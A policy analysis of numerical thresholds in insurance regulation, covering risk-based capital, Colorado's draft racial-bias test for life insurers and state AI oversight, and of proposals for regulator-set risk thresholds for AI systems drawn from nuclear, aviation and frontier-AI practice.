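Regulators also use fixed numbers to oversee insurers' solvency, through a system called risk-based capital. An insurer needs capital, the excess of its assets over its liabilities, to absorb unexpected losses. States once set a flat dollar minimum, so a small, cautious company had to hold about as much capital as a large one with risky investments. In the early 1990s the NAIC replaced this approach with a formula, which the states wrote into law.

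The formula gives each kind of risk a charge in dollars and then combines the charges. It does not simply add them up, because an insurer is unlikely to suffer its worst investment losses and its worst claims in the same year. In simplified form:

required capital = *R*₀ + √(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + *R*₃² + …)

Here *R*₀ covers risks such as the failure of an affiliated insurer, and the other terms cover risks that the formula treats as independent, such as falling asset values or underestimated claims. If *R*₀ is $10 million and the three other charges are $60 million, $30 million and $20 million, the total is $10 million plus $70 million, or $80 million, whereas adding all four charges would give $120 million.

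Half of that total, $40 million in this case, is the "authorized control level". Regulators divide the insurer's actual capital by it, and the resulting percentage determines what happens next.

| Capital as a share of the authorized control level | In the example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200% | Below $80m | The insurer must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Below 150% | Below $60m | The regulator also examines the insurer and orders corrections |
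| Below 100% | Below $40m | The regulator may take control of the insurer |
| Below 70% | Below $28m | The regulator must take control, with narrow exceptions |

The first two levels are triggers. An insurer at 190% can keep selling policies while it explains what went wrong and how it will recover. Insurers a little above 200% may also have to submit a plan if their results are getting worse. The number works much like a limit only at the lowest level, and even there the regulator can wait up to 90 days if the insurer is likely to make up the shortfall.

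The percentages are the same for every company, but the dollar amounts differ. A uniform threshold can therefore account for local differences if the underlying measure already does. This approach depends heavily on the measure, which regulators are still working on after more than 30 years. In December 2025 an NAIC task force adopted guiding principles for using, maintaining and updating the system, according to the law firm Willkie's *NAIC Report 2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025). The task force first had to choose between two wordings of "equal capital for equal risk". It is also checking the different formulas for gaps and inconsistencies, as the accounting firm Forvis Mazars' *December 2025 NAIC Related Activity* (2026) explains.

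The NAIC's model law also bars insurers from advertising their ratios and regulators from using them to set prices. The ratio is meant to identify weak companies, and it is a poor guide to which of two healthy companies is stronger. Someone who publishes an error threshold for AI may find it harder to stop buyers from using the measure to rank systems.

### Uniform standards for some products

States have agreed on common rules for life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care insurance through the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, which has operated since 2006. A company can file a product once with the compact's commission and, if approved, sell it in every participating state. The rules deal largely with contract terms, such as what a policy may exclude and how long a customer has to pay a late premium.

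The compact does not cover car insurance, home insurance or ordinary health insurance. These depend more on local conditions such as roads, storms, court awards and hospital prices, and states disagree most about how to price them fairly. By contrast, the risk on a life insurance policy changes little when its owner moves from Ohio to Arizona. California and New York have not joined the compact, and member states can opt out of individual standards.

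A common number can conflict with a state's own law. The compact's standard let life insurers refuse to pay if a customer died by suicide within two years of buying the policy, while a Colorado statute limited that period to one year. When an Amica Life customer died by suicide in the second year, the company refused to pay, citing the compact's standard. In 2020 Colorado's Supreme Court held that the state legislature could not give an interstate commission the power to override a statute. States that wanted a common AI threshold would have to settle in advance which rule prevails when the threshold conflicts with state law.

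### Common questions about AI without a common number

The NAIC has so far used only shared principles and questions for AI. Its model bulletin, adopted in December 2023, states that existing insurance law applies to decisions insurers make with AI. It calls for each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, with stronger controls where the potential harm to consumers is greater. It also encourages testing for errors and unfair discrimination but does not set a maximum rate for either.

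Consumer advocates called the effort "devoid of any guidance", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides*. Kathleen Birrane, who led the work as Maryland's commissioner, described the bulletin as "not the last word, just the next word". Regulators have since disagreed about the next step. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, wanted to move towards model laws or regulations. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, thought tougher rules were premature and preferred to learn more about what insurers were doing.

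The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which twelve states began piloting in March 2026, is closer to Ommen's approach. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton) reported in December 2025 that insurance trade groups had heavily criticized it. At that time, ten companies were due to take part, and regulators were still discussing how to define a high-risk model and measure an insurer's use of AI.

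Version 5.0 of the questionnaire, which the NAIC released for comment in September 2026, has four parts. In the first, an insurer counts its AI systems and models in areas such as underwriting, claims and fraud detection. In the second, it describes its governance, including who is responsible and how it oversees outside vendors. In the third, it gives details about individual high-risk models, such as how it checks them for accuracy and unfair discrimination and when it last did so. The fourth lists 24 types of data, from crash histories to facial recognition and social media, and the insurer reports which models use them and where the data come from. Regulators can shorten the questionnaire or add to it.

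Part of the count depends on a materiality threshold, the dollar amount above which a model's financial effect matters. A regulator can set this amount or let the insurer choose its own and explain why it considers the amount appropriate. Suppose two insurers use similar models to estimate future claims, and an error in either could cost $5 million. If one insurer sets its threshold at $1 million and the other at $10 million, only the first will report its model as financially material. The second may have good reason for its higher threshold, since $5 million is trivial to a large insurer, but regulators cannot compare the two counts directly.

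Insurers also set their own criteria for a high-risk model, which determine how much they report in the third part. The supplement defines inherent risk in terms of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting, so an insurer that followed the definition closely might give a low rating to a model that wrongly denied thousands of small claims. Regulators can catch this because insurers must separately count models that directly affect consumers, and must provide a full list of models with the consumer impact of each if asked. But someone in the insurance department has to read the list and challenge the rating.

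Regulators and insurers also argued about whether to include generalized linear models, because insurers have used them in ratemaking for decades. Version 5.0 counts them in separate columns from generative AI and other machine learning. This seems a sensible compromise, since a familiar model can still discriminate unfairly, but regulators usually need to ask fewer new questions about it.

Some companies would prefer more precise rules in some areas. Another NAIC group has drafted a framework for overseeing the vendors that supply insurers with data and pricing models. The comments it received included a request for an objective definition of "material change", according to the minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). A vendor that must report every material change has reason to want a number, because without a clear definition it has to guess which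 software updates count.

The NAIC planned to revise the supplement twice more and consider version 7.0 for adoption at its autumn meeting in Dallas, scheduled for 14–17 November 2026. Its plan for the pilot makes clear that states do not have to wait for the NAIC. Connecticut, one of the twelve pilot states, has proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026). Colorado, also in the pilot, has gone further and worked on a numerical test for bias.

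### What gets a number

Ease of measurement does not fully explain where insurance regulators set numbers. They set them for capital and loss ratios, which come from accounts that every insurer prepares under similar rules. But they have never set a minimum for the accuracy of a pricing model, which is also not especially hard to calculate.

Whether insurance regulators use a uniform number depends largely on whether the same value means the same thing at different companies. An insurer with too little capital for its risks endangers its customers whether it sells car or life insurance. But the fairness of a price ratio between two classes of driver depends on each company's claims, so regulators have generally relied on each insurer's evidence instead of a fixed ratio.

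The age ratio for health insurance does not fit this pattern, because Congress fixed a number even though the true cost ratio varies between insurers. Congress was deciding who should pay for whom, as California's voters did when they ranked rating factors and the European court did in its ruling on men and women. Legislatures, voters and courts made these decisions because actuarial evidence could not settle them. Setting an allowable error rate for an AI system would often involve a similar choice, since fewer missed cases usually mean more false alarms for other people.

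A threshold for accuracy alone may also leave out things people care about, such as human involvement in decisions. Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, told the August meeting of the NAIC committee about a health insurer whose almost fully automated claims process was more accurate than its usual one. Most people he had discussed the example with still preferred substantial human involvement, even if the outcomes were worse.

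The type of threshold seems to depend on how much control the company has over the result. An insurer sets its own prices, so it can always obey a three-to-one limit, and a flat limit is reasonable. It cannot fully control its capital or its loss ratio, since a hurricane or a mild flu season can change either, so regulators use triggers, refunds, averages over several years and allowances for small numbers. An AI system's error rate also depends partly on chance and on the people it happens to assess, so the insurance precedent supports starting with a trigger and reserving a flat limit for the worst results.

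## Attempts to give insurers a common test for bias

Colorado has tried to turn the general ban on unfair discrimination into a numerical test for racial bias. In September 2023 its insurance division drafted a rule for life insurers that specified what to measure, how to test it, what gap to allow and what should happen if the gap was larger. The division had not adopted the rule by June 2026, but most of the objections to it would also apply to a common bias threshold for AI in other fields.

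### The 2021 statute

The draft was meant to carry out a 2021 law on how insurers use outside consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and social media activity, and algorithms that rely on such data. The law forbids unfair discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021) defines this to include using data or a model that correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to a "disproportionately negative outcome" for people who share it. To count as unfair discrimination, the outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

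That last condition keeps part of the traditional cost test. Suppose a life insurer rejects more Black applicants because it uses a credit score that correlates with race. The insurer has a defence if the score predicts deaths well enough to account for the extra rejections.

The statute does not define how much correlation is "reasonable". The legislature told the insurance commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance after meeting insurers and consumer representatives. The rules had to give insurers a way to show that they had tested their models, and a reasonable time to fix any problem. Insurers do not have to ask customers their race, and their submissions stay confidential, although the commissioner can publish aggregated data.

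### The draft test

The Colorado Division of Insurance released a draft regulation, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, on 27 September 2023 and took comments for about a month, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Under the draft, an insurer that used outside data in underwriting would first use every applicant's name and address to estimate whether they were Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or White.

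The insurer would then compare approvals using a logistic regression (a model of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome). It could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If the difference between a group and White applicants had a p-value below 0.05, the insurer would check its size. Testing would stop if the difference was below 5 percentage points, but the insurer would have to test individual variables if it was 5 points or more.

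For premiums, the insurer would run a linear regression with the same controls on the premium per $1,000 of cover. If a group's premiums differed significantly from those of White customers, the insurer would check whether the group's rate was at least 5% above the average for all policies. If so, it would again have to test individual variables. Insurers would repeat all the tests every year and report the results to the division.

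Suppose an insurer approves 90% of White applicants, 86% of Asian Pacific Islander applicants and 84% of Black applicants, after adjusting for the control variables. Its Hispanic customers pay $2.12 per $1,000 of cover, compared with an average of $2.00 across all policies. Both approval gaps with White applicants are statistically significant, as is the difference between what Hispanic and White customers pay.

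| Result | Size | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap, Asian Pacific Islander applicants | 4 points | Testing stops |
| Approval gap, Black applicants | 6 points | Test each variable |
| Premium, Hispanic customers | 6% above average | Test each variable |

On a $250,000 policy, the premium difference comes to $30, since the customer pays $530 instead of $500.

The same 5-point gap in approval rates can correspond to very different gaps in rejection rates. If an insurer approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the second group is rejected twice as often. If the approval rates are 60% and 55%, the second group is rejected only an eighth more often. The premium test has a similar problem, because the average for all policies includes the group's own policies. A group that pays 6% more than everyone else is 5.7% above the average if it holds 5% of the policies, but only 4.1% above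 if it holds 30%. The same price gap would trigger further testing for a small group but not for a large one. Comparing each group's average premium with that of White customers would avoid this.

### Testing each variable

The figure of 5 only triggers the draft's next stage, which is much stricter. The insurer would fit two models of its decisions or premiums using all its variables, adding estimated race to one of them. It would then compare each outside variable's coefficient in the two models. If a coefficient differed at all, the draft would deem that variable, and any model using it, unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer would have to start fixing the problem immediately.

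There is a sensible idea behind this comparison, which resembles the Federal Trade Commission's check on credit scores: if a score partly stands in for race, adding race to the model should take over some of its effect. But the draft allows no tolerance, and with real data the coefficients nearly always change a little. In a linear model with a single minority group, the change is:

coefficient without race − coefficient with race = *g* × *d*

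Here *g* is the premium gap between the groups after controlling for all the other variables, and *d* is the rise in the group's share of customers with each unit of the variable being tested, holding the others fixed. Suppose the remaining gap is $0.05 per $1,000 of cover and each extra unit of the score goes with a 2-percentage-point rise in the group's share. The coefficient changes by only $0.001, but the variable still fails the test, because it passes only if *g* or *d* is exactly zero. In the logistic model for approvals, a coefficient can change even if the variable has no association with race.

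The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), the profession's public policy body, similarly told the division that adding variables to a regression changes the coefficients and can cause an insurer to fail the test. In practice, the 5-point trigger would work much like a limit, because an insurer with an approval gap of 4.9 points could stop testing, while one with a gap of 5 points would have to treat almost every outside variable as discriminatory.

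Setting a minimum size for the change in a coefficient would greatly affect how many insurers fail. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, ran a similar test on prices quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The change was statistically significant for all 34 but exceeded their threshold for only 16. Under the usual statistical formula, it was not significant for any of them, because that formula treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty in the change. Huang and Hooker had data on ZIP codes rather than individual customers, so their results are better as an illustration of the method than as evidence that any particular insurer discriminates. But a regulator who wrote "any difference" into a rule could fail every insurer or none, depending on the formula and on whether the difference had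 to be significant.

### Whether the draft fits the statute

The variable test also fits the statute poorly. The law targets negative outcomes that go beyond what losses can reasonably explain, but the draft does not require any data on deaths or claims. A credit score could therefore fail the test even if it predicted mortality very well.

The permitted controls include age and smoking, which account for some differences in mortality. They leave out health, and the Academy asked why. Without a control for health, an approval gap could reflect differences in illness between groups, even though the statute lets life insurers use medical information that is directly related to mortality.

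The division could reply that the statute only requires testing "to the extent practicable", and that its definition of unfair discrimination starts with "include", which leaves room for other kinds. This is a fair defence of a rough screening test, but a weak defence of a rule that deems a variable unlawful. The test would be much closer to the law if insurers could defend a flagged variable with mortality data, as they would in an actuarial justification.

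### Large and small insurers

The Academy also objected to the use of p-values, which, for a given gap, shrink as samples grow and so count against large insurers. Suppose nine in ten applicants are White and the rest are Black. Leaving the controls aside, an insurer with 50,000 applicants that approves 90% of White applicants and 89% of Black applicants would have a p-value of about 0.03. An insurer with 1,000 applicants that approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants would have a p-value of about 0.11, even though its gap is six times as large.

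The 5-point requirement removes most of the unfairness to large insurers, because a 1-point gap would not trigger further tests however small its p-value. The more serious problem is that testing would also stop for the small insurer, whose 6-point gap might be real. The Academy asked the division to consider how to test companies with too little data, such as small or fraternal insurers (member-owned societies).

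Huang and Hooker also point out that the lack of a significant difference does not show that a model is fair. They recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to establish that two medicines work alike. The insurer has to show that its gap lies within a set tolerance, and the result is pass, fail or insufficient information. In a simple version, an insurer passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its gap is within 5 points of zero. The large insurer's interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 points, so it passes. The small insurer's runs from about zero to 12, so the result is insufficient information. A regulator could then ask it to combine several years of data, as health insurers already do for the medical loss ratio. Someone would still have to choose the tolerance, but small insurers could no longer pass just because they had few customers.

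### Estimating race from names and addresses

The draft requires a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts this for first name and address:

P(race | names, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

In a simple case with two groups, an applicant has a surname whose holders are 40% Black and 60% White, and a first name twice as common among Black people as among White people. The applicant's area is home to three times as large a share of the Black population as of the White population. The odds that the applicant is Black are (40 ÷ 60) × 2 × 3, or four to one, a probability of 80%.

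*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compares these estimates with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. The method also labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

These errors would usually make a gap look smaller, because each estimated group contains people from the others. About 11% of the voters labelled White were Black. If an insurer's estimates had the same error rates, and it approved every other group at the same rate as White applicants, a true gap of 6 points for Black applicants would appear as about 0.74 × 6 − 0.11 × 6, or 3.8 points. The insurer would not have to test further. The measured gap would reach 5 points only if the true gap were nearly 8.

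However, the errors are not random and can also make a gap look larger. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Based on reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Misclassifying some voters should have reduced this gap to $1.71 by mixing the groups, but the gap based on estimated race was $3.42. This is probably because the method relies partly on address, so it is better at identifying Black people in mostly Black areas, where premiums were also higher. Location probably matters more in this study than it would in life insurance, because every premium was a local average for a standard driver.

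The Academy noted that insurers' results could also vary with the census data they used and with whether they gave each person a single label or a set of probabilities. Without some estimate of race, though, most insurers could not run the test. An estimate with errors this large may be good enough to start an inquiry, but it is a poor basis for declaring a variable unlawful. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, and suggest that a trusted third party could instead hold data on race and run the tests without sharing the data with insurers.

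### Why 5?

The draft does not explain why the trigger is 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums. The Academy offered to help the division set a threshold but had no figure to recommend. Still, some people in the industry saw the need for one. *Algorithmic accountability and proxy discrimination in life insurance*, a paper from Gen Re, which insures other insurers, states that interpreting such a test "needs a threshold".

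A somewhat arbitrary trigger is acceptable if crossing it only leads to further questions, as with the NAIC's 5% p-value. The missing explanation for the threshold matters more in Colorado's draft because almost any outside variable would fail the next stage. The division could have run the test on several insurers' past data and published how many would exceed 3, 5 or 8 points. Insurers and consumer groups would then have known the likely effect of each threshold when they argued over it.

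### The life insurers' counter-draft

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade body, had objected to the level of detail in an earlier Colorado proposal on how insurers should govern their use of data. Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* quotes the ACLI's senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, calling the state's approach "extremely prescriptive". In June 2024 the ACLI presented its own version of the testing rule.

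The counter-draft kept the sequence of a screening test followed by tests of variables and remedies, but let insurers choose how to estimate race. In a July letter, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) supported this flexibility, including the use of several methods to produce a range of results. It also suggested that insurers look for variables that "materially" contribute to a gap. That qualifier would add the tolerance missing from Colorado's draft, though insurers and the division could disagree about what was material. The Academy also doubted whether insurers received enough life insurance applications from Colorado to produce statistically significant results.

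After a public meeting in September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants who considered premiums a poor outcome to test, because many factors outside the models affect them. It again asked that the rule address sample size.

If insurers could choose how to estimate race, they could adopt better methods as they appear. But their results would be harder to compare, and an insurer near the threshold could pick whichever method gave the smallest gap. Requiring insurers to report the results of every method they tried would reduce the temptation to do this.

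### What Colorado adopted

Colorado did adopt a separate governance rule, which has applied to life insurers since November 2023. It requires them to have board oversight, an inventory of their models and outside data, and procedures for detecting and correcting racial discrimination. The state extended the rule to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption*. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues note in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) that health insurers must also make a human provider ultimately responsible when they use such models in decisions to deny or modify requests for care.

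The governance rule requires insurers to describe their quantitative tests for discrimination in an annual report. But the Colorado Division of Insurance had not adopted a testing rule, and life insurers asked what to report. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the division waived the description for the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025 but expected it in later reports.

In June 2026 the division removed that end date. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and lasts for each type of insurance until the division adopts a testing rule for it. Until then, life insurers can leave the description out of their reports due each 1 December. All three types of insurer must still look for racial discrimination and correct it, but for now each insurer can decide how large a gap has to be before it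 acts.

### New York, Connecticut and California

Other states have asked insurers to test for bias without setting a numerical threshold. Speakers quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers cannot escape 'bias testing' going forward, speakers say* warned insurers not to count on uniform rules soon because regulators were using different definitions.

New York's financial regulator issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in 2024 on the use of AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. It expects insurers to check whether their models disproportionately affect protected groups and, if so, to look for a legitimate explanation and a less discriminatory alternative. As Xin and colleagues note, the regulator also anticipates that insurers may estimate race when they don't have the data. It suggests several statistics but sets no value that an insurer must meet.

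This leaves insurers a lot of room to choose how they measure bias. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule from US employment law. But the odds of rejection are 1.7 times as high for Black applicants. The letter suggests both statistics, among others, and an insurer that reported only the ratio of approval rates would appear to have a much smaller problem. A regulator can reduce this difficulty by specifying which statistic insurers must use, even if it does not set a limit.

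The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) issued a bulletin on how insurers should govern AI and what records it might request when examining them. Its December 2026 proposal goes further. As Rodriguez describes it, insurers would have to test continually and have a halting mechanism, but these duties don't include numerical limits. Unless the final rule specifies what test result should lead insurers to change a model or stop using it, each will have to choose its own threshold.

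California is at an earlier stage. Its November 2026 survey asks insurers how they use and oversee AI, what role outside vendors play and how AI has affected their operations. Insurance Journal reports that answers are due by 30 December and that the state will hold a public workshop on 15 December on topics including fairness, human oversight and responsibility for vendors' technology. The insurance department has not proposed a numerical threshold and will use the responses to decide whether it needs new safeguards.

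## The case for thresholds fixed by regulators

Until Colorado adopts a testing rule, its insurers can decide how large a racial gap has to be before they act. Supporters of fixed thresholds want a public body to make such decisions and companies to prove that their systems comply. Most recent writing on the subject concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But the main arguments also apply to hospital alerts and self-driving cars.

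### Who bears the risk

Patients don't choose the cut-off for a hospital's sepsis alerts, and pedestrians don't choose the software in an approaching car. Engineers can estimate the risk to these people, but not how much of it they should have to accept, because that means weighing their possible injuries against benefits that may go to somebody else. If the decision is a value judgment that binds people who never agreed to it, a body that answers to the public should make it.

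Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that "private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough.'" In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the same Berkeley research centre, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that decisions about tolerable risk "cannot be left to industry actors alone". They cite a survey in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. A third party need not be a regulator, however, and Newman and colleagues also want academics and civil society groups to take part.

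This argument is weaker when people can easily refuse the risk, as an adult can with an AI writing assistant. It also addresses only who should decide, so a regulator could legitimately conclude that each hospital should choose its own threshold. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poorer one, which is a reason for public decisions but also for countries to reach different decisions.

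### Profit and harm to others

A company can set a threshold honestly and still set it too high. Suppose it would earn $10 million from releasing a system, and its customers would gain another $5 million. The system has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm to other people, but the company could pay only $200 million before going bankrupt. Its expected loss is therefore $2 million, so it expects to come out $8 million ahead. The expected harm to other people is $20 million, which is more than the $15 million that the company and its customers would gain.

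For this reason, Koessler and colleagues conclude in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that regulators have "more legitimacy and better incentives" than companies to set thresholds. The argument depends on the company not paying for all the harm it causes. If the company in the example were liable for all of that harm, it would expect to lose $10 million and would not release the system.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, used expected utility theory to examine the same problem in Norway's offshore oil industry, where regulations require operators to write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They concluded that criteria written by operators would not in general serve society, and that the authorities should write the criteria if there are to be fixed ones. Aven and Vinnem (2004) had proposed managing offshore risk without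 fixed criteria, relying mainly on whether safety measures were cost-effective.

A threshold fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company that has spent heavily on a model to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to understate that risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may produce artificially low estimates, and suggest that regulators check them or require outside assessors.

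A regulator that sets a threshold but leaves the measuring to the company removes only part of the company's conflict of interest. In aviation, for example, Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, as "major" rather than catastrophic, so aviation's strictest limit did not apply. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

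### One measure for everyone

AI developers' own thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes three developers' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and an outsider could not tell from this which company was being more careful.

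Vague wording adds to the difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons as a valid concern but too imprecise to enforce consistently. Developers also measure increases in risk from different starting points, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A model might add a lot of risk compared with an internet search but hardly any compared with a rival's latest product.

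These differences limit what a regulator can enforce. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a shared standard. A developer that promises little therefore faces less risk of a penalty than one that promises a lot. A common minimum would reduce this advantage and still let companies adopt stricter thresholds.

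In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan find that governments commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies must prove they meet the standard. They call the AI industry's reliance on limits it sets itself "an inversion" of this practice. But their examples support a common regulator more strongly than a common numerical threshold, because Britain's nuclear regulator judges each plant's safety case individually and medicines regulators weigh the benefits and risks of each drug.

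### Competition between companies

Safety measures take time and money, and customers often can't tell how good they are. A company that cuts back on them can release its products sooner, and its rivals may then have to follow or lose business. This can happen even if every company would prefer stricter standards for the whole industry. Anterola and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". There is some evidence that developers have loosened their own limits.

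Thresholds based on added risk can also let total risk rise without anyone rewriting them. Suppose each new model may add up to 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, compared with the models already on sale. After five releases, the total increase could be 10 points, even though every company complied. Raman and colleagues call this kind of comparison a slippery slope. A regulator could prevent this build-up by requiring every new model to be compared with the same fixed baseline.

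*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project scenario in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. In the scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative judgments, so they are not evidence of how well a real cap would work.

The competition argument assumes that buyers can't judge safety. A hospital that tests sepsis software on its own patients can reject a poor product, and competition might then improve quality. Regulators can also face competitive pressure, though it is disputed whether American states loosen their rules to attract insurers.

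### How other industries chose their numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive looked at the risks people already accept in ordinary life, such as driving, when it considered nuclear power. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between that level and the public limit, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

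If 10,000 people each faced the maximum public risk, one of them would die each year on average. At a risk of 1 in a million, one would die every century. The HSE's approach therefore leaves a wide range in which the right level of safety depends on the plant and the cost of improving it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead compared the risk from reactors with the risk from other accidents. Under the goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a plant could add at most 5 in 10 million. Because such a small risk is hard to estimate, the NRC also uses a more practical target of less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

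Behrens and Özcan say operators must demonstrate the core-damage figure. But according to Koessler and colleagues, the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether its general requirements for plants are strict enough. They recommend a similar approach for AI, in which a regulator, or failing that a company, would first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which model capabilities would push risk above that level without extra safeguards. For now, they would base release decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities, because estimates of the risk itself are too unreliable.

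The aviation limit came from accident records. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains the first steps in deriving it, and Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives the last step.

| Step | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes | 1 in 1 million |
| About 10% of these are due to failures of aircraft systems | 1 in 10 million |
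| Divide by an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit thus applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. If designers assumed 1,000 types instead of 100, they would need a limit of one in 10 billion for each type to meet the same target for all systems together. Anyone who applies aviation's limit to AI also has to decide what counts as a single type of failure.

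All of these methods still require judgment. Many regulators use a threshold of 1 in a million for an individual's yearly risk of death, but Koessler and colleagues suggest that this may be because they copied one another. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Germany does not assess the frequency of major industrial accidents, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*.

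### Proposed numbers for AI

Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds in eight areas, from biological weapons to discrimination, but express most of them in words rather than numbers. One is that a model should not be "substantially more useful" than existing sources to someone planning an attack with biological weapons. Their more precise examples use *x* and *y* in place of actual percentages. For discrimination, they refer partly to "acceptable industry standards", which would give companies considerable influence over the limit.

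Two proposals from 2026 include numbers. In one of them, *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to prove that its system complies. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which could fail at most once per billion operating hours, a limit taken from aviation.

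To test the system, the developer would start with images in which it correctly detects a pedestrian, add glare, scratches or sensor noise, and estimate how often these changes would make it fail. The developer would then average the results and add a margin for sampling error. Because the test starts only with images that the system gets right, a system that missed one pedestrian in ten in good conditions could in principle pass.

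The number is also too small for the proposed statistics. Levy and Perl calculate the margin using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For a margin of *t* and a probability of error of *α*, the number of test images is:

*n* = ln(1/*α*) ÷ 2*t*²

Under Hoeffding's inequality, 99% confidence with a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion trials. Even a simple test that allowed no failures would need about 4.6 billion independent trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but a regulator could not use a limit of one in a billion without a much more efficient test.

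Anterola and colleagues propose a more practical threshold for cyberattacks, based on a simulated corporate network in which an AI system has to complete a 32-step attack. A model would need extra safeguards if it ever completed the whole attack within 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. No model released before 2026 had done so, but two models released in April 2026 have. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six.

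The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success always meets this requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The regulator would therefore have to fix the number of attempts as well as the budget, as Anterola and colleagues recommend.

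They did not propose a number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too limited. They describe their cyber threshold as verifiable but not yet enforceable, since no authority can make every developer comply.

### Too little evidence for a number

Aviation regulators could start with accidents per million hours because aircraft had already flown many millions of hours. Approved designs also changed fairly slowly, so past failures were a reasonable guide to future ones. AI developers can replace a model within months, and Levy and Perl accept that some uses of AI have no accident record on which to base a limit. To deal with frequent updates, they propose repeating the test after every material change.

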